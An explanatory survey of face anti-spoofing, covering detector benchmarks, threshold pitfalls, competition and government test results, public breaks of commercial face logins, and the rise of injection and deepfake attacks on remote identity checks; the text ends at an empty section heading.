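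Feng and colleagues tried 15 pretrained networks in the four-dataset test. A version of DINOv2 did best, with an average AUC of 0.963. Self-supervised networks generally scored higher, but Swin Transformer, which was trained on labelled images, reached 0.955 and slightly beat CLIP, so the kind of pretraining doesn't fully explain the differences in scores.

Pretraining on general images is also not enough unless the network is trained further on attacks. When Ibrahim and colleagues put a simple classifier on top of DINOv2 and left the network unchanged, the average HTER was 22.6%. They then used low-rank adaptation, which keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and trains only a small correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, to give W′ = W + BA. This lowered the error to 13.1%. With the newer DINOv3, the same method lowered it from 24.6% to 10.9%.

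Feng and colleagues also collected published results for the four-dataset test and for a harder version in which detectors train only on MSU-MFSD and Replay-Attack. The figures below are HTERs in percent.

| Method | Three training sets, average | Two training sets, tested on CASIA-FASD | Two training sets, tested on OULU-NPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRDG (2021) | 15.67 | 31.28 | 33.35 |
| SSAN-R (2022) | 9.82 | 30.00 | 29.44 |
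| DiVT-M (2023) | 7.08 | 20.11 | 23.61 |
| GAC-FAS (2024) | 6.52 | 16.91 | 17.88 |
| Feng and colleagues' own detector (2026) | 7.63 | 8.29 | 12.11 |
| FLIP (2023), with language | 3.01 | – | – |
| CFPL (2024), with language | 2.98 | – | – |
| I-FAS (2025), with language | 1.33 | – | – |

With two training sets, DRDG's error rates were around 32%, not much lower than those of the detectors that Jia and colleagues had tested. SSAN-R cut the average error by more than a third in the standard test, which uses three training sets, but hardly improved on DRDG with two. With three training sets, Feng and colleagues' DINOv2 detector was slightly worse than the best earlier methods that didn't use language, but with two it was far better.

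The fall from 15.67% to 1.33% overstates what better methods achieved, because the three language-based detectors were trained on more data. *CPG-PAD* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) marks their results as using an additional training set, CelebA-Spoof, which covers more than 10,000 people. Without it, CFPL's error was 3.60%. I-FAS is also very large for the field, with 3.1 billion parameters compared with 87 million in Feng and colleagues' detector.

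### The newest results and their thresholds

CPG-PAD builds on CLIP. It finds visual patterns in CLIP's features that help spot attacks, such as cut holes and fold lines, and trains the detector to locate them. Its average HTER was 2.08% without CelebA-Spoof and 1.19% with it, lower than I-FAS. *DBCF*, a detector designed mainly for deepfakes, came out in September 2026 with an average HTER of 3.71%.

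These figures are hard to rank because the researchers did not all choose the threshold the same way. Feng and colleagues set it on the test data, at the point where the two error rates were equal. An operator cannot do this in deployment, because it requires labelled examples of both attacks and genuine users from the new conditions in advance.

Choosing the threshold on the test images can hide a large error. Suppose a detector gives genuine faces scores spread evenly between −0.9 and −0.5 and gives attacks scores between 0.1 and 0.4, so a threshold of −0.2 makes no errors. If a noisier camera adds 0.5 to every score, genuine faces score between −0.4 and 0, and the old threshold rejects half of them, for an HTER of 25%. A researcher who picks a new threshold on the test images would still report an HTER of 0%, and the AUC would still be perfect.

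Thresholds can fail even within one dataset. On Replay-Mobile, one detector that Jia and colleagues tested seemed to reject no genuine users at thresholds meant to let through 5% or 10% of attacks. But on the test videos, those thresholds let through every attack.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the threshold from the test scores may make results look too good, and they repeated their main test with a threshold chosen from a validation set. CPG-PAD's average error rate rose only from 2.08% to 2.28%, so choosing the threshold from the test scores explains very little of this detector's low error.

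Other detectors from 2026 also did fairly well with thresholds their developers had fixed beforehand. In *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) adapted CLIP by having it predict the features of hidden parts of the face. They froze the threshold before the test and had an average error of 3.74%. But they used labelled development images from the target dataset to choose among saved versions of the network, so the target was not entirely unfamiliar. DINOFAS, with a threshold from a validation split, had an average error of 9.09%, but 17.25% on Replay-Attack.

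Test data can also influence a detector when researchers judge its settings by their error on the four target datasets, even if no images from those datasets appear in training. Zhang and colleagues tried five weights for one part of the training loss and call one optimal because it gave the lowest average error on the four-dataset test, 2.08%. The other four gave errors from 2.80% to 5.12%. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise report an error of 9.09% for their full method and more than 13% for every version with part of the training objective removed.

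Strict settings still reject many genuine users. When set to miss 1% of attacks, CPG-PAD rejected 5.0% of genuine users on average and FLIP rejected 8.0%. For the bank with 500 attackers among 100,000 applicants, CPG-PAD's rates would produce about ten false alarms for every attacker caught.

### Newer and larger target datasets

The four standard datasets date from 2012 to 2017, and the attack screens in Replay-Attack are an iPhone 3GS and an iPad. Researchers have reported results on these datasets for years, so published methods have probably come to suit them.

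Still, detectors have become much better at handling unfamiliar recordings. Yusuf and colleagues repeated the 2013 design, with one training dataset and one test dataset, and fixed the threshold before the test. When they trained on Replay-Attack and tested on CASIA-FASD, their error was 4.63%, compared with 61.33% for LBP-TOP. In the other direction it was 13.13%, compared with 50.64%. These are large improvements, even allowing for the help they had in choosing the network. Their error averaged 11.36% over all 12 pairings of the four datasets, about three times as high as when they trained on three datasets.

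Errors are higher on larger and more varied targets. When Yusuf and colleagues trained a detector on three of the standard datasets and tested it on CelebA-Spoof, it missed 11.3% of the attacks and rejected 10.2% of the genuine faces, for an HTER of 10.74%. *Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting for Open-World Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) proposes training on just one of the four standard datasets and testing on collections with many other kinds of attack.

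Zhang and colleagues ran a similar rotation with CASIA-SURF, CeFA and WMCA, which cover more kinds of attack and recording conditions. CPG-PAD's average HTER was 9.91%, almost five times its error on the older datasets, though some of the increase may come from the attacks rather than the cameras and rooms. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected 71% of the attacks in CASIA-SURF and 67% of those in WMCA, but only 12% of those in CeFA. When CelebA-Spoof was added to the training data, the detection rate rose to 74% on CeFA but fell to 61% on CASIA-SURF.

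## Does a detector catch a kind of attack it was never shown?

A good detector almost always catches some unfamiliar attacks but often misses others. In a 2024 competition, the winning entry caught every image of a bobblehead doll modelled on the victim, but accepted 35% of the faces projected onto a flat surface. Both attacks were new to the competition.

### New attacks and new recording conditions

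A detector can fail because the attack or the recording conditions are unfamiliar. The four-dataset test mostly measures how well detectors work under new recording conditions, so a good score doesn't show that a detector has learned how silicone differs from skin.

*Decoupled Representation Learning for Face Presentation Attack Detection under Smart Glass Capture* (Ramachandra, Vetrekar and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that mostly varies the recording conditions. The researchers filmed live faces and silicone masks through camera glasses in a corridor, outdoors and in cars. A detector trained on the car recordings and tested on the others is therefore tested on the same kind of attack in a new setting. The dataset is less informative about masks in general, because its 72,000 attack images show only four masks.

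New attacks also differ in how much the detector's designers know about them. *Deep Tree Learning for Zero-shot Face Anti-Spoofing* (Liu, Stehouwer and colleagues, 2019) calls an attack "unseen" if the designers know of it but have no examples in the training data, and "unknown" if they have never thought of it. Anyone who tests on a public dataset can find out what it contains, so most published results concern unseen attacks. Designers can prepare for those, for instance by choosing a method suited to detecting masks.

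### Leaving one attack out

Until 2019, studies of unseen attacks had covered only prints and replays. Liu and colleagues then released SiW-M, with 1,630 videos of 493 people and 13 kinds of attack: prints, replays, five kinds of 3D mask, three kinds of make-up and three objects that cover part of the face.

The standard test on SiW-M leaves out one kind of attack at a time. *On the Effectiveness of Vision Transformers for Zero-shot Face Anti-Spoofing* (2020) describes the procedure:

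1. Train the detector on 80% of the live data and on 12 kinds of attack.
2. Test it on the other 20% of the live data and on the 13th kind.
3. Repeat until each kind of attack has had its turn.

All the data come from one collection, so a failure is probably due more to the attack than to the camera. But the test is easy in one respect, because the training data still include attacks similar to the one left out. For example, a detector tested on transparent masks has trained on four other kinds of mask.

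The average over the 13 rounds can also hide one kind of attack that usually gets through, and an adaptive attacker would choose that kind every time.

Liu and colleagues' own detector tries to exploit the resemblance between attacks. It sorts images through a tree with three levels of forks. At each fork, the program takes the image's features x, subtracts the average μ of the known attacks that reach that fork, and measures the result along v, the direction in which those attacks differ most:

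φ(x) = (x − μ) · v, with ‖v‖ = 1

Images with a negative value go left and the rest go right. Each of the eight end points has its own classifier, trained to separate live faces from the attacks that arrive there. A new attack should therefore reach the same end point as the known attacks it most resembles. Liu and colleagues report that the tree beat earlier methods on several tests of unseen attacks.

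The tree did much worse when it had few kinds of attack to learn from. *Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting for Open-World Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) reports open-world tests of detectors trained on just one of the four standard datasets, so the only attacks in their training data were prints and replays. The test data came from SiW-Mv2, a later version of SiW-M with 14 kinds of attack. The tree's average half total error rate (HTER) was 43.6%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing, and nine of the 16 methods had HTERs above 40%. Both the cameras and the attacks differed from those in training, so we can't tell how much of the error comes from each.

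The best method had an average error of 22.3%. It is based on the idea that a new attack is often a new mixture of familiar traces. A silicone mask, for example, may combine an odd reflection with altered skin texture, which prints or replays may show separately. The method learns a small set of visual patterns and recalculates their weights for each image. In the one pairing that the researchers examined closely, which used CASIA-FASD as the training data, removing the patterns raised the error from 10.1% to 26.7%.

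The researchers broke down the errors for the same pairing by attack. Most kinds had error rates below 3%, although the detector had trained only on photos and screens. Rates were highest for make-up that disguises the wearer and for cosmetic make-up, followed by paper glasses and novelty "funny eye" glasses. These leave much of the real face visible, so a detector has little evidence of an attack. This pairing is the method's most favourable case, since the researchers also used it to compare the method's settings. With the other three training datasets, the method's error on SiW-Mv2 was between 24% and 29%.

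### Detectors trained only on live faces

One-class detectors address unseen attacks by learning only what live faces look like and flagging anything that differs too much, whereas two-class detectors learn from both live faces and attacks.

Two measurements, printing dots and shine, each scored from 0 to 10, can illustrate the case for one-class detection. Suppose live faces score about 1 on both, while prints score 8 for dots and 1 for shine. A two-class detector can separate them by rejecting any face that scores above 4.5 for dots, but it would then accept a silicone mask that scores 1 for dots and 7 for shine. A one-class detector that accepts only faces within 3 points of a typical live face would reject the mask, which is 6 points away.

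However, the one-class detector also rejects a sweaty user who scores 5 for shine under a bright lamp, because it has no attack examples from which to learn that dots matter more than shine. *SLIP* (2025) argues that live faces should vary less than attacks between training and use, which favours one-class methods, but that without attack examples those methods easily mistake irrelevant changes for signs of an attack.

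One-class detectors have mostly done poorly in experiments. *Hyp-OC* (2024), which proposes one, says that two-class detectors can become biased towards the attacks they trained on, but that one-class methods still perform far worse. Training on more varied live faces helps somewhat. In *Use of in-the-wild images for anomaly detection in face anti-spoofing* (2020), adding everyday photos to the training data greatly increased the AUC on an unfamiliar dataset, but a workable threshold was still hard to find, judging by the HTER.

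Newer methods try to supply the missing knowledge about attacks through text. SLIP trains only on live images and uses text prompts to simulate whether an attack-related object covers a live face. *Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) also trains only on live images, and proposes 21 tests that each pair live faces from a second dataset with one kind of attack.

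### The LivDet-Face competitions

LivDet-Face is a better test of how detectors cope with attacks their developers may not have prepared for, because the organisers test entries on hidden images. *Face Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Face)* (2021) introduced the series as an independent assessment, and the lowest error on still images that year was 16.5%. The lowest still-image error was 4.93% in the second edition, which Igene, Hossain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Face Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Face)*. The attacks also changed between editions, so the fall is only a rough measure of progress.

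The 2024 organisers tested nine image detectors on 2,235 genuine images and 15,277 attacks. They provided a few examples of some attacks but no official training data, and they kept two kinds of attack secret, high-quality 3D masks and videos of genuine users on a screen. Bobbleheads and projections onto flat surfaces and 3D masks were new that year. Each detector had to score every image from 0 to 100, and any score below 50 counted as an attack, so nobody could adjust the threshold afterwards.

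The table shows the percentage of each attack that the three leading teams' detectors missed.

| Attack | Anonymous winner | IDLiveFace | WVU, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 12.72 | 2.42 | 2.29 |
| Screen replay | 3.61 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Half-face cloth mask | 2.47 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Low-quality 3D mask | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High-quality 3D mask | 3.60 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Silicone mask | 0 | 1.42 | 2.13 |
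| Projection on a flat surface (new) | 35.07 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Projection on a 3D mask (new) | 5.02 | 0 | 4.85 |
| Bobblehead (new) | 0 | 0 | 14.44 |
| **False alarms** | 1.34 | 10.60 | 18.93 |
| **Average error (ACER)** | 4.93 | 5.53 | 9.90 |

IDLiveFace missed none of the new attacks, but it rejected about eight times as many genuine users as the winner. It may have recognised the projections as fakes, or it may simply have been stricter about everything. The winner's 12.72% error rate on printed photos shows that an old attack can still be a problem.

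WVU's image detector, from West Virginia University, was a one-class method. The team trained a network to compress live faces and rebuild them. A face unlike those in training should come out badly, so the detector flags an image when this error is too large:

error = average over all pixels of (original − rebuilt)²

It caught nearly all the attacks but rejected almost a fifth of genuine users, a common weakness of one-class methods. Some of those rejections may have been processing failures, which the rules counted as false alarms when the face was genuine.

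A system with extra sensors also missed some attacks. The only hardware entry, from the German company Dermalog, combined colour, depth and thermal cameras. It rejected none of 33 genuine presentations and caught 75 of 80 attacks. All five misses were 3D masks, including three of the ten high-quality ones. Igene and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to masks that had been warmed to body temperature.

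### NIST's test of 82 detectors

Ngan and colleagues ran a larger test in 2023, with 82 detectors from 45 developers. They used about 21,000 genuine presentations and 20,000 attacks in nine categories. All the detectors checked for impersonation, and 27 could also check for evasion.

NIST kept the attack types secret at first to discourage developers from tuning their detectors to them. Afterwards it named only the types that several developers detected well. The unnamed types may not have been new to the detectors, since public documents describe every type in the test and developers could have trained on them.

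The next table shows the percentage of impersonation attacks missed in still images at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best detector differs from row to row. The last column shows the results when the scores of four detectors are combined.

| Attack | Best detector | Tenth-best | Four combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print or replay | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Print or replay, edges hidden | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0 | 6 | 0 |
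| Type 7, undisclosed | 1.2 | 42 | 0.6 |
| Type 1, undisclosed | 7 | 47 | 0.4 |
| Type 4, undisclosed | 13 | 59 | 10 |

At least ten detectors easily caught ordinary prints and replays. On the undisclosed attack types, the tenth-best detector missed between 42% and 59% of attacks, so an operator who bought a generally good detector could still be badly exposed to one of those types.

The second row covers the same kind of attack as the first, but with the images zoomed in to hide the edges of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands. One detector from the Spanish company Alice Biometrics missed none of the attacks in the first row. It fell out of the top ten in the second, so it must have missed about 6% or more of those. Some detectors apparently relied on a visible frame or hand, which an attacker can keep out of the picture by holding the photo closer.

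The miss rate also depended on the detector's purpose. The best impersonation detector missed 13% of Type 4 attacks, but the best evasion detector missed 62% of the same images. Ngan and colleagues suggest that developers designed the two kinds of detector to catch different attacks.

Even the perfect scores on prints may not carry over to other conditions. NIST's images came from a camera in a fixed position, with cooperative people near the centre of the picture. Two detectors from the American company ID R&D missed no ordinary prints or replays in NIST's test. A year later, the company's IDLiveFace entry missed 2.4% of the prints in LivDet-Face, even though its false-alarm rate was much higher. The two tests may have used different versions of the company's software.

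### Why combining detectors helped

For the last column of the table, Ngan and colleagues added the four detectors' scores. They don't explain why this worked, but a likely reason is that the detectors made different mistakes. If one gives an attack a score of −0.2 and the others give it 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the total still clearly indicates an attack.

Suppose all four separate live faces from attacks equally well on average, and each score contains random error with variance σ². Averaging the scores keeps the gap between the two groups but changes the variance of the error to

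σ² × (1 + 3ρ) / 4,

where ρ is the correlation between the detectors' errors. If the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), their typical size halves. If ρ is 0.8, it shrinks by only 8%. By this reasoning, the four detectors' errors on Type 1 attacks had little in common, because the missed-attack rate fell from 7% to 0.4%. On Type 4 attacks it fell only from 13% to 10%, which suggests a shared blind spot.

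The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked detectors that had already done well on the same images. Combining detectors can also make detection worse. Four evasion detectors together missed 15% of the zoomed photos, while the best single one missed 6%.

How detectors are combined also matters. Aeminium, a University of Coimbra entry in LivDet-Face 2024, had separate detectors for suspicious surroundings, prints, replays, moiré patterns and masks, and used whichever score was most suspicious. This gives several detectors a chance to flag an unfamiliar attack, but a genuine user has to pass all of them. If five detectors each had an independent false-alarm rate of 10%, they would reject 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of genuine users. Aeminium's image detector rejected 48%, which the team attributed to how it combined the scores.

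### Nylon masks

In *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (November 2025), Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues tested an attack that uses masks anyone can order online. An Etsy seller prints the victim's photo on stretchy nylon, which the attacker pulls over their own head. The researchers bought 28 of these masks and took 51,218 attack images of people and mannequins wearing them, plus 3,760 genuine images of 100 people.

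They then ran five published detectors without further training. Each detector came in four versions, each trained on a different set of three older datasets, none of which contained nylon masks. When people wore the masks over their faces, the average equal error rate was 2.0% for the best detector, 3.4% for the next and 17.4% for the worst. The camera was also new to the detectors, so the best two had low error rates even though both the attack and the recording conditions were new.

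Manasa and colleagues think the masks are detectable because they show blur, stretching and a loss of fine texture. A nylon mask is a printed picture, so a detector trained on paper prints may recognise some of its flaws. Make-up on real skin leaves fewer such traces, which would explain why it was harder to detect in the open-world tests.

But similarity to known attacks doesn't guarantee a good result. The worst detector had four versions, trained on different older datasets, and its error varied so much between them that the standard deviation, 20.8 percentage points, exceeded the average. The same method could therefore be good or nearly useless against the same masks. The detector that did best when people wore the masks did worse when a mannequin wore one, with an error of 6.7%. Even these figures depend on a threshold chosen using the nylon images themselves.

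## How long did the defences of real products last?

Face logins that relied on an ordinary camera were often beaten soon after somebody tried a photograph, and the best-known fix lasted about a month. Phones that measure depth have held up far better. Commercial systems that check selfies for banks and government offices vary widely. In US government tests, a few stopped every attack, while one failed on 88% of the prints and screens.

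### Five public breaks

The table covers breaks that used a physical or displayed imitation. The dates are those of the first public demonstrations, which may be later than the first successes.

| Product | Launch | Public break | What it took | Repair | Did the repair hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face login on Lenovo, Asus and Toshiba laptops | About 2008 | February 2009 | A photo of the owner | Researchers advised the makers to withdraw the feature | – |
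| Android Face Unlock | October 2011 | November 2011 | A photo of the owner | Blink check, mid-2012 | For about a month |
| Five camera-based login systems | Before 2016 | August 2016 | A moving 3D model built from social media photos | No common repair | – |
| Windows Hello | July 2015 | December 2017 | A printed infrared photo of the owner | Stricter check in 2017 versions of Windows | Yes, against such prints |
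| Face ID | 3 November 2017 | About a week later | A $150 mask and detailed measurements of the owner's face | Apple announced none | – |

The laptops took the least work to break into. A group at Hanoi University of Technology showed that simple photographs were enough to log in on machines from all three makers. De Freitas Pereira and colleagues cite this as evidence of how easily an attacker could fool deployed systems.

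Google announced Face Unlock in October 2011, and by mid-November people had shown online that a picture of the owner would unlock the phone. Google had warned users that the feature was less secure than a PIN. According to de Freitas Pereira and colleagues, Google added a blink check in response to these demonstrations. A blink is good evidence of a live face only while attackers don't know about the check, and in August 2012 testers got past it with an edited photograph that appeared to blink.

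In 2016, researchers at the University of North Carolina defeated a more demanding kind of check. Several of the five login systems they tested looked for movement or depth in the camera image, on the assumption that an attacker would have only a flat picture or an old recording. The researchers collected social media photos of 20 volunteers and built a 3D model of each face, which could move, blink and change perspective on a screen as a real head would. Four of the systems accepted the models, for between 55% and 85% of the volunteers. The fifth accepted none of them, but it did accept models built from good indoor photos, so the poor quality of its users' public pictures probably protected them.

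Windows Hello, Microsoft's face login, uses an infrared camera, so an ordinary colour photo doesn't fool it. In December 2017 the German security firm SySS showed that a suitably prepared print of an infrared picture could still unlock it. This attack was harder than those on the laptops of 2009, because an attacker is unlikely to find a frontal infrared portrait of the victim online. Versions of Windows released earlier in 2017 already rejected the print if the computer had a compatible camera and the owner had turned on a setting called enhanced anti-spoofing. People who hadn't updated or had left the setting off were still vulnerable. In 2021 another firm got past Windows Hello with an injection attack, in which a fake camera supplied an infrared picture. A better check for paper would not have stopped this attack.

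### Depth-sensing phones

Face ID, Apple's face login, came out with the iPhone X. A projector casts more than 30,000 infrared dots on the face, and an infrared camera a short distance to one side photographs them. The nearer a surface is, the further its dots shift sideways in the picture:

shift = f × b / z,

where f is the focal length of the camera in pixels, b is the distance between projector and camera, and z is the distance to the surface. Suppose f is 1,000 pixels and b is 25 mm. A dot on a cheek 300 mm away shifts by 83 pixels, and a dot on the tip of the nose, 30 mm closer, shifts by 93. On a flat photograph held at 300 mm, both dots shift by 83 pixels. However good the print is, it has the wrong shape.

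A mask can copy the shape of a face. About a week after the iPhone X went on sale, the Vietnamese security firm Bkav, which grew out of the Hanoi group that had broken the laptop logins, announced that its mask had unlocked one. The materials cost about $150, but the firm also needed a detailed scan or measurements of the owner's face. Most other people who tried elaborate masks failed. An attack like this might be worth the trouble against a head of state, but hardly against an ordinary person whose phone has been stolen.

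Depth sensors therefore made attacks much harder, though not impossible, and they protected only people whose phones had them. In 2019, ten years after the Hanoi demonstration, the Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond published a test of the original attack, in which a photograph unlocked 42 of 110 phone models.

A limit on attempts adds protection separate from the detector. Face ID asks for the passcode after five failed scans. If a mask has a 10% chance of success at each independent attempt, an attacker has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting in within five attempts. If the mask has a 1% chance at each attempt, the overall chance is about 5%. A bank that accepts online applications gets less protection from such a limit, because a fraudster may be able to start again under another name.

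### What the dates measure

Going by the dates alone, Face ID was the weakest product in the table. It lasted about a week, while Windows Hello lasted more than two years. But a famous new phone attracts many more attackers than a laptop feature that few people use. If N teams work on a product, and each has the same small chance λ of breaking it in any month, the average wait for the first break is

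1 / (N × λ) months.

If two teams each had a 5% chance per month of breaking a product, it would take them ten months on average. If a thousand teams each had a 0.1% chance per month of breaking a second product, it would take them one month, even though that product is 50 times harder for any one team to break.

Public reports are also a biased sample of what attackers try. People rarely publicize attacks that fail, which makes products look weaker than they are. Criminals who find a method that works have good reason to keep it secret, which makes products look stronger than they are. There is no good way to tell which bias is larger.

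Even a genuine success can be hard to interpret, because Face ID updates its stored record of a face as the owner ages or grows a beard, and it can do so after the owner fails a scan and types the passcode. Someone who tests a mask on their own phone and keeps entering the passcode could, in principle, train the phone to accept the mask. A convincing demonstration therefore has to start from a fresh enrolment and report how many attempts failed. Of the five, the North Carolina study comes closest to this, since it gives success rates over 20 people for several products.

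A demonstration also does not amount to mass fraud. A thief who unlocks phones with photos needs each victim's phone and a picture of its owner. Remote identity checks are more vulnerable because the attacker supplies the camera, chooses the lighting and never has to meet anyone. It would help if somebody attacked many products in the same way and published the failed attacks too.

### Laboratory certification

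Vendors can pay a laboratory to attack their product and certify the result. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for its passwordless login standards, runs two such programmes. One covers the biometric part of a login device, and the other covers face verification for remote identity checks. The alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets out both. Laboratories accredited by the alliance do the testing. The face programme follows ISO standards and includes deepfakes, according to the alliance's *Battling deepfakes with certified identity verification*.

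A certificate is better evidence than a vendor's word, but it applies to one version of a product and to the attacks that the laboratory made. It also leaves out any failures that came before it. Suppose a laboratory presents 150 attacks and requires the product to stop them all. If the product really misses 1% of such attacks, and the attempts are independent, it passes with probability

0.99¹⁵⁰ = 22%.

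If the vendor can retake the test twice after failing, the chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.78³, or about 53%, even if the vendor changes nothing. A product that missed 10% of the attacks would practically never pass, so certification can still reject bad products. It is much less useful for ranking good ones or tracking their accuracy from year to year.

### The 2024 government test

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run two larger comparisons at its Maryland Test Facility. The first, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD) of 2024, covered six active and 15 passive systems. DHS chose them from 25 applications and considered them broadly representative of the state of the art.

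About 660 volunteers served as genuine users, and the testers carried out more than 1,200 attacks. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, volunteers and attackers used the active systems live, while the passive systems classified images the testers had already collected, as in NIST's (2023) algorithm test. DHS sorted attacks into classes A, B and C, in rising order of sophistication, and wanted both the false-alarm rate and the missed-attack rate below 3%. It looked at the worst result across phones and kinds of attack, which is a much harder standard than an average.

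Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports a median error rate of 2% on screens and printouts, but one system's rate was 88%. An organisation that bought that system would have been almost as exposed as the laptop owners of 2009.

More advanced attacks got through more often. Among the active systems, 10 of 12 combinations of product and phone type met the limit for class A, but only six did for classes B and C. The passive systems met the limit in 21 of 45 cases, presumably 15 systems with three classes each.

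As with the perfect scores on Print-Attack in 2011, the number of attacks limits what these results prove. If a system stops all of n independent attacks, the highest missed-attack rate p that remains plausible at the 95% confidence level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 1,200 attacks, p is 0.25%. For 100 attacks of one class, p is 3%, so detecting all 100 is barely enough to show that a system meets the DHS limit.

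The active systems' security came with false alarms. None of them met the limit, and the median system accepted genuine users only 85% of the time, so a bank using it would turn away nearly 15,000 of 99,500 genuine applicants. Error rates averaged 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for older people. The median passive system rejected no genuine users, though the worst accepted only 62% of them.

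Howard and colleagues, who include staff of the test facility, point out that RIVTD's passive test used well-lit pictures taken under supervision. Those conditions helped systems avoid false alarms in their own study of commercial products. Seven of the nine systems kept false alarms within 3% on all three phones when staff guided users in office light, but only four did when an app took the selfie automatically. In near-darkness, one system rejected 66% of users on an iPhone 14 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22.

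Howard and colleagues warn that operators may loosen the threshold in response to complaints from rejected customers, and that the system will then miss more attacks even in good light. A defence can therefore weaken even if no one invents a new attack.

### The 2025 rally

DHS followed the demonstration with the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) in 2025. The results, published in March 2026, cover six active and 12 passive systems. Only one of the 12 passive systems met the limit for missed attacks, and only two of the other 11 came close, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Eight of the 12 met the limit for false alarms, so most of them were convenient for honest users but let too many attackers in.

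The successful passive system, from the American company Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. By Paravision's own account, the next-best passive entry missed eight times as many attacks, which would be about 14%.

Three of the six active systems met the missed-attack limit. One of them, from Identy.io, stopped every attack, but its false-alarm rate of 6% was one percentage point too high. The only active system to meet every limit, from the French company Idemia, missed 3.3% of attacks and rejected 4.8% of genuine users. A transaction took 23 seconds on average, compared with 2.3 seconds of processing for Paravision's passive system.

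A product could stop the hardest attacks and still miss easier ones. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that a passive system from the American company Aware stopped all class C attacks but exceeded the limit on missed attacks, so its misses must have come from classes A and B. Aware's active system, by contrast, stopped every attack in those two classes. Identy.io's announcement, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), equates classes A and B with Levels 1 and 2 of the certification tests by iBeta, an American laboratory. If that is right, Aware's passive system missed the kinds of attack that vendors routinely pay a laboratory to test.

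### Do the two government tests show a trend?

The same department ran both tests at the same facility, but the details of the tests make them much weaker evidence of a trend than that suggests.

| | 2024 demonstration | 2025 rally |
|---|---|---|
| Systems tested | 6 active, 15 passive | 6 active, 12 passive |
| Limit for false alarms | 3% | 5% |
| Met the false-alarm limit | 0 active, 9 passive | 2 active, 8 passive |
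| Limit for missed attacks | 3% | Apparently above 3% |
| Stopped every attack | 2 active, 2 passive | 1 active, 0 passive |

Idemia's active system passed in 2025 while missing 3.3% of attacks, so the limit for missed attacks seems to have been slightly looser than in 2024. The limit for false alarms was certainly looser. Both active systems that met the 2025 limit for false alarms might have failed by the 2024 standard, and Idemia's would have.

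The last row is the best one to compare, since stopping every attack means the same thing under any limit. Four of 21 systems stopped every attack in 2024, and one of 18 did in 2025. If the five perfect scores had fallen at random among the 39 entries, the 2025 test would have had one or none of them about 22% of the time, so the drop could easily be chance. A perfect score is also harder to get in a test with more attacks or more varied ones.

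Following one company is slightly more informative. Idemia's active system stopped every attack in 2024, and the company's entry missed 3.3% in 2025. Either the attacks had become harder or the product had changed, but we can't tell which from the two scores. The companies that can be followed are also an unusual group, because DHS withheld the vendors' names and those with poor results had little reason to identify themselves. For example, Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that ID R&D came forward as the maker of a passive system that stopped every attack in 2024.

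To measure whether products are falling behind attacks, DHS would have to keep some old attacks in each new test and run some old versions of the software against the new attacks. If an unchanged detector did well on the old attacks and badly on the new ones, the attacks would be the cause. Neither published comparison separates the effect of new attacks from the effect of software changes in this way.

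Later rounds may make this easier. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) reports that DHS plans to hold recurring tests and to name vendors from the third rally onwards. The second rally uses harder datasets than the first and adds deepfake detection, so a fall in scores between the two would again be hard to interpret.

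## What changed when attackers could generate a face and feed it past the camera?

A detector that stops nearly every printed photo and screen replay can still accept a generated video that bypasses the camera. In tests published in 2022, two commercial services let through fewer than 5% of replayed photos and videos but more than 40% of the best deepfakes. Defenders have since begun to check where a video came from as well as what it shows.

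### No paper, screen or mask

Most of the cues that older detectors use, such as printing dots and moiré patterns, appear when an image is printed or shown on a screen and then photographed again. An injection attack sends the system a file that hasn't been rephotographed, so the file may contain none of these cues.

An attacker can inject an ordinary video of the victim instead of a generated face. The unaltered video shows live skin, a rounded head and a real pulse. A perfect passive detector ought to classify it as live, because only its origin is wrong. Extra sensors don't help if the attacker can replace their signal too, as with the fake infrared camera that got past Windows Hello in 2021.

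Generated faces have their own flaws, such as seams where the new face meets the old one, flicker between frames, and errors when the head turns far to one side. These flaws have little in common with the dots in a printed photo, and they vary between generators, so a detector has to learn them separately.

### Following instructions with someone else's face

The two main ways to make a deepfake of a moving face are face swapping and reenactment. Face swapping starts from a video of another person, often the attacker, and replaces the face with the victim's. Reenactment starts from a picture of the victim and makes it copy the movements in another video. Unlike a recording, a live swap can respond to an unexpected request, because the attacker performs the requested action.

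*Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) sets out the problem formally. The system compares a photo x from an identity document with a video V, and accepts the user if

FV(x, V) = verified and LD(V) = detected,

where FV is face verification and LD is liveness detection. An attacker with the victim's photo submits V = G(x), the output of a generator G. The video looks like the person in the photo, so it passes face verification, and it shows the requested movements, so it passes liveness detection. Nothing in the formula requires the person who moved to be the person in the photo.

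### Commercial services under deepfakes

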